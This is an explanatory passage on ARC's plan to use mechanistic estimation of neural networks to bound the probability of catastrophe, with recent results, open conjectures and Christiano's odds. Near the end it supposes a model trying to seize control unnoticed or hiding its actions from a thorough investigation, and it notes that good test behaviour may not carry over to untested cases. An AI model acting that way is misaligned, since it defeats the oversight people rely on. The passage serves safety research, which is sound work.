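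ARC's plan for neural networks has similar steps:

1. Watch the model's training to detect structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour.
3. Combine the estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to calculate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make this probability acceptably small.

Watching the training matters because a finished program's workings can be hidden. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would.

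The plan depends on the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that an estimate based on structure can always be at least as good as one based on random tests. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, and its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under that rule, a model's good behaviour in every test would not count as evidence that it behaves well in untested cases.

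So far, the method works mainly on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports more accurate estimates than random tests for a simple type of network with random weights, without running the network. Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder. Christiano says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, including those in its own test collection, AlgZoo. ARC also describes its work on detecting structure as half-baked and says it does not fully understand any non-trivial example.

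ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always beat random tests by a specific margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that achieve this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, that mechanistic estimates can at least match random tests, remains open.

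Christiano estimates about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Even if this succeeded, people would still have to judge what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it thoroughly. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to seize control, even if nobody has noticed the attempt. But it could stay low if the model could hide its actions from a thorough investigation.
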